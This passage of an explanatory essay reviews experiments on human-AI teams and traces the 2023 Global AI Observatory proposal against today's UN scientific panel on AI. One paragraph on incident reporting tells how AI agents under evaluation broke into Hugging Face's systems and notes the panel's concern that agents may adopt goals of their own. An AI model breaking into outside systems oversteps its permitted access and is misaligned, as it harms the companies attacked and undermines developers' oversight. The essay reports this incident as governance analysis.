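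The pattern was the same, with augmentation at 0.53 and synergy at −0.35. Only 171 of the effect sizes, fewer than one in ten, came with a score for the AI alone, which is needed to tell whether the person was helping. The study's own checks on the agents covered only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI model agreed with 90 per cent of the agents' decisions on which abstracts to keep and 83 per cent of those on full papers, and it found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers it checked.

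Dividing the work was associated with better results on both tests, as Malone would hope. The 2024 review had found only three experiments that gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. Explanations, which had made no difference before, were now associated with larger augmentation. The researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, and they say controlled experiments are needed.

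Better models may make synergy harder to reach. The two formulas imply that when the AI outperforms people, synergy equals augmentation minus the AI's lead. If a newer model spotted 95 per cent of the fake reviews and people still spotted 55 per cent, the model's advice would have to improve people's score by more than 40 points for the combination to beat the model alone. Since *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which are slow to appear, many of the systems in it are probably weaker than the models that did the reviewing. People could still contribute information the model lacks, such as what a client said on the phone. But average accuracy will become a weaker reason to keep them in the process.

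Both reviews collected experiments in which a human worked with an AI system, rather than experiments on superminds of many people and many machines. Research on such groups has started. *AutoAnalysis* cites field experiments by Ju and Aral on teamwork with AI agents, and one by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on generative AI in teams. No one has yet published a general test that predicts which teams of people and AI will do well at their next task, as Woolley and Malone attempted for human teams.

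### From the laboratory to Mulgan's institutions

Mulgan chairs the committee behind the collective intelligence chapter of the science radar published by GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances for diplomats and policymakers. The chapter predicts that simple AI facilitators for group discussions will become common within five years and that artificial agents will join teams as equal members within 25. It also warns that adding AI to teams can "degrade performance as often as improve it", and cites the 2024 meta-analysis and a paper on productivity losses from generative AI.

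The warning is useful, but the meta-analysis doesn't quite support it. Vaccaro and colleagues reported the average size of gains and losses, and did not say that the two were equally frequent. Their result also depends on what the team is compared with. On average, a team does better after it adds AI, and does worse only than the AI working alone, an option many public bodies could not choose. A minister who read the chapter might therefore turn down a tool that would have helped.

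Mulgan can learn much less from the experiments about why institutions go wrong. The most relevant result is the one on turn-taking, because a group in which two people do all the talking resembles an agency where nobody contradicts the director. But Woolley and Malone assigned people to groups at random for an afternoon. Nobody had a boss in the room, a budget to defend or a career to lose, which are the things that keep clever people quiet in Mulgan's theory of collective stupidity. *AutoAnalysis* states that its estimates do not establish how working with AI affects an organisation's performance, or people's skills, over the longer term.

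The two tests are also hard to apply to a government. They require a score that everyone accepts, and a health ministry that saves money but lengthens waiting lists has no single score. They also require comparing people and AI working together with each working alone, and nobody can run a ministry all three ways under the same conditions. Gains to individuals may not produce an equal gain for the group. Doshi and Hauser, in a 2024 paper that *AutoAnalysis* cites, found that generative AI made individuals more creative but new content less diverse overall. If 50 cities used the same model to draft their flood plans, each plan might be better than the one the city's staff would have written, but all 50 might overlook the same weak point.

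## The 2023 proposal for a Global AI Observatory

In 2023, Mulgan, Malone and four co-authors proposed a Global AI Observatory (GAIO) that would collect and share facts about AI, leaving governments to decide what to do about them. In *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023*, they pointed out that people know very little about what is happening in AI, even though the field is founded on data. They argued that governments cannot sensibly regulate what they do not understand.

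### Six authors and three versions

The non-profit Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs published the proposal in July 2023. Two of the co-authors, Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, came from the Collective Intelligence Project. The others were Joshua Tan, who directed the Metagovernance Project, and Lewis Hammond, from the Cooperative AI Foundation.

A longer version appeared in the magazine Noema, with biographies of Mulgan and Siddarth. It is written in the first person singular and ends by thanking the other five, including Siddarth, for working on the first version of the proposal, so the "I" is evidently Mulgan. He may well have led the work, but none of the published texts shows who wrote what.

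*The world needs a global AI observatory*, a version by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues on the website of MIT's management school, gives GAIO four functions instead of six. It leaves out the shared data about AI, the model laws and the rules on access to models. It also leaves out a remark that "wild claims of existential risk" had easily distracted the media and politicians.

There is no evidence of what Malone thought of the remark. He may have been responsible for these cuts, since he teaches at the school and the remark is also in Mulgan's Noema article. But all six names are on both the long text and the short one, and an editor may have wanted a shorter article. The remark fits poorly in the proposal, because the same text bases its case on the claim that no country will benefit from "out-of-control AI".

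### The climate panel as a model

The six authors took their model from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN set up in 1988. IPCC scientists normally review published research rather than run new experiments, and they write long reports on what it shows. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) explains that representatives of 195 governments then approve a summary line by line. The process takes five to seven years, but a government that has approved every line finds it hard to dismiss the result.

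GAIO's members would include governments, scientific bodies and universities. They would nominate the experts, and scientists would do most of the work. It would concentrate on "facts and analysis more than prescription". For example, it might report how often a hiring program wrongly rejects older applicants, but it would not tell a country to ban the program. This is because governments with different political aims could still use the same facts. In 2023 China was proposing to ban language models that produced content subverting state power, while the authors expected the United States to want as much freedom as possible.

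Facts are not always neutral. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticized a later UN report for defining AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. He argued that this attempt to sound neutral was itself political, because it made those people's responsibility harder to see. GAIO would face the same problem when deciding what counts as an AI system or a harm. It could publish its definitions and record disagreements about them, but it would still have to choose them.

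The climate analogy has a more practical limit. Scientists can measure air temperature without an oil company's permission, but much of the latest information about AI belongs to the companies that build it. Pouget and colleagues add that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than climate change, and more closely tied to national strategic interests.

Mulgan, Malone and their co-authors recognised that GAIO would have to differ from the IPCC. It would assess new developments far faster. It would collect information from thousands of scientists and citizens, using the methods of collective intelligence that Mulgan and Malone study. It might also have a whistleblowing scheme like the US government's, which pays employees generously for reporting harmful or illegal acts. The MIT version includes the crowdsourcing and the whistleblowing scheme but does not mention speed.

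The IPCC's kind of legitimacy is hard to achieve quickly, because extensive review takes time and involving governments in the drafting can slow the work further. Pouget and colleagues therefore recommended two reports. Governments would help write a broad, slow one at the UN, and independent scientists would write a faster one each year on the risks of advanced AI.

The UN chose speed and independence for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN Scientific Panel for short. The panel published a preliminary report in July, about three months after its first meeting. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no government has to approve what they write. They were selected through an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications, according to Digital Watch's *Independent UN AI panel formed to guide evidence-based global governance*, whereas GAIO's members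 would have nominated its experts.

Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have some part in guiding the panel, and that richer countries strongly opposed this. He also notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. Because the panel is independent of governments, it has to gain through its procedures some of the authority that the IPCC gets from its governments, and it has had to write those procedures itself.

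Nobody has yet tried crowdsourcing on the scale proposed for GAIO. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) comes closest, but its more than 100 contributors were experts, not members of the public. A large crowd could be useful because a teacher in Nairobi and a programmer in Seoul might notice the same new behaviour in a chatbot weeks before any laboratory published a paper on it. However, the proposal does not explain how GAIO would check thousands of such reports or stop a company from flooding it with favourable ones.

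### Incidents and a registry

GAIO's first function was a global database of incidents. Each entry would record, in a standard form, what an AI system was for, how people used it, what went wrong and how its developers had trained and tested it. If a hospital in Spain found that a triage program missed heart attacks in women, a hospital in Chile that used the same program could look up the entry and check its own patients. Mulgan, Malone and their co-authors gave the more alarming example of AI that helps someone create a dangerous pathogen. They also hoped that standard reports would reduce misunderstandings between countries in an AI arms race.

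The database would depend on people reporting their own failures. Companies have an obvious reason to stay silent, and a country that reported honestly would look more dangerous than one that reported nothing. Some entries could also do harm, since a detailed account of how an AI system helped design a pathogen might help someone else do the same.

Parts of this function exist. The UN Scientific Panel lists independent incident databases at MIT and at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and notes that the European Union will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) mentions a Californian law of September 2025 that requires developers of large models to disclose incident reports and protects whistleblowers. There appears to be no worldwide duty to report incidents. The UN panel cannot help with the arms race either,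 because the General Assembly confined it to non-military AI.

Even a well-documented incident can be hard to classify. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made this the subject of its first thematic brief, a short assessment between annual reports. The panel's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. The panel was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that this treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery. The panel did not ignore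 the company's part, so the dispute is mostly about emphasis. But a standard form for reporting incidents would need to record the cause, and people would disagree about it in the same way.

The second function was a registry of the most important AI systems, so that governments would know which ones to watch. GAIO would choose the systems by how many people they affect, how many hours people spend with them and how much is at stake. Ideally, GAIO would also set rules under which outsiders could examine the models.

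The three criteria can conflict, and the proposal does not specify how to weigh them. A chatbot that 500 million people use for an hour a week scores far higher on the first two than a program that helps judges decide on bail for 20,000 defendants a year. But a mistake by the bail program can put someone in jail. The registry would also go out of date quickly, and it would miss many private versions of models that anyone can download and modify.

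The Carnegie Council's *A Framework for the International Governance of AI* (2023), published the day before the main proposal, describes a more elaborate version of GAIO. It would have four registries, covering harmful incidents, new applications, each system's history of tests and updates, and the origins of data, code and models. The registry of tests and updates would help countries that cannot afford to test systems themselves. Mulgan attended at least one of the two workshops behind the framework, though attendance did not imply endorsement. Malone is not on the list of participants.

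Singapore already had a registry in 2023, according to Mulgan and colleagues, but no global one appears to exist. Secrecy is the main obstacle. The UN panel reports that government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. Mulgan and colleagues expected companies to cooperate once they saw that they could not control the agenda for long without pooling knowledge, but GAIO would have had no power to make them do so. Whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps, but an employee who broke a confidentiality agreement would need the protection of a national or state law, such as California's.

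### Data and working groups

The third function, which the MIT version leaves out, was to bring together basic facts about who spends money on AI, where, in which fields and for what uses. According to the proposal, many sources for these facts already existed, but nobody had put them together in an easily accessible form.

This is one of the better-served functions. Stanford's annual AI Index tracks measures including national strategies, laws, public spending and large computing clusters. It put American public investment in AI at about $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024, against $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. Those figures show a finance minister how little of the field the government pays for. But the Index is a university project that relies on what others publish. For instance, its data on national strategies show what governments have announced, not whether they have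 done it. GAIO would have had the same trouble with private investment, which the 2023 proposal called very opaque, unless member governments made companies disclose more.

For the fourth function, working groups would study the effects of AI on areas such as jobs, education, the media and healthcare. They would collect data and research, and produce interpretations, forecasts and measures of harm and benefit. The same technology can have different effects in different places, so averaging results across countries can be misleading. The UN panel cites an American study in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15 per cent, in relative terms, in occupations exposed to AI. It also cites Danish data that show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages.

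The UN panel covers many of these topics, with findings in seven areas including the economy, health and education. But its mandate is to synthesise existing research, and it says most of the evidence comes from high-income, English-speaking settings. GAIO's working groups would also have organised data collection. If nobody has studied how chatbots affect schooling in rural Ethiopia, the panel can report the gap, but a GAIO working group could have asked a university there to collect the data.

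### Model laws and an annual report

GAIO's fifth function was to offer governments policy options and perhaps help with legislation, including model laws they could adapt. A small country with no specialist lawyers might start from a model law on incident reporting instead of drafting one from scratch. GAIO would draw on other countries' rules and evidence of how well they had worked.

That evidence is thin. The UN panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument for AI and reported that people rarely measure their effects in practice. A model law is also prescriptive, even if nobody has to adopt it. If GAIO published a law requiring licences for large models, a government that opposed licences would have reason to distrust its facts as well. The MIT version avoids this conflict because it does not include model laws. The UN panel must stay "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive",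 so it could not easily supply them either, although it plans a brief on how well governance instruments work. No global body appears to supply model laws on AI in the way the proposal intended.

The last function was an annual report on the state of AI, with predictions about technologies likely to come into use in the next two or three years. This is the part of the proposal that has come closest to being realized. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, has chaired the International AI Safety Report since its first edition in January 2025. He also co-chairs the UN panel, whose next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

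A yearly report has proved too slow. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained why they had published an update before the report's second edition. Since the start of that year, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts, had risen from about 5 per cent to about 25 per cent. The UN panel uses thematic briefs for the same purpose, and the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* lists another from November 2026. The GAIO proposal had anticipated the need for quick assessments. However, as Oweke points out, the UN panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

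Forecasting is harder still. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Over two years, the length would grow about 11-fold at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one. A labour ministry could take a forecast this wide as a reason to prepare, but could not use it to identify which jobs will change first.

### One body or several

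In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil argued against giving so much work to one organisation. He wrote that autonomous weapons, facial recognition and economic development need different institutions, and that a global AI agency without a specific mandate would struggle to agree on anything. He was writing about such agencies in general, and mostly about ones that would regulate, whereas GAIO would only gather facts and give advice. He also thought the UN could be a useful source of information for poorer countries. His objection still has some force, because a body that tracked pathogens, school software and investment would need many kinds of expert and might do none of it well.

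Mulgan, Malone and their co-authors feared "multiple unconnected efforts" that each achieved too little. This has partly happened. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* describes several scientific assessments of AI safety as moving largely in isolation, including the UK-funded report that Bengio chairs. Pouget and colleagues recommended having several bodies, so this isn't necessarily a failure, but they also wanted the bodies to coordinate and share staff. Bengio's two posts provide one link between the main assessments, though a shared form for reporting incidents would probably do more to connect them.

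### Did the proposal have any influence?

There is no known evidence that GAIO influenced the UN Scientific Panel or the other bodies that now do parts of its work. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) traces the panel to a UN advisory body that recommended it in September 2024, and traces the plan for that advisory body to 2020, three years before GAIO. The Stanford AI Index and the OECD's policy observatory also predate the proposal, which cites both.

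Mulgan acknowledged in Noema that people had been discussing an IPCC for AI for several years. Apollo Research (2025), which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, also recommended a "UN AI Observatory" in its comments on the UN advisory body's interim report. The similarity between GAIO and the UN panel is therefore weak evidence that one led to the other.

The proposal could have reached the UN panel through UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology. They hosted the 2023 workshops that Mulgan took part in, and both now provide staff for the panel's secretariat. The only documented use of the proposal is in *The Forever Crisis*, a 2024 book on global governance by Adam Day, who heads the Geneva office of the UN University's policy research centre.
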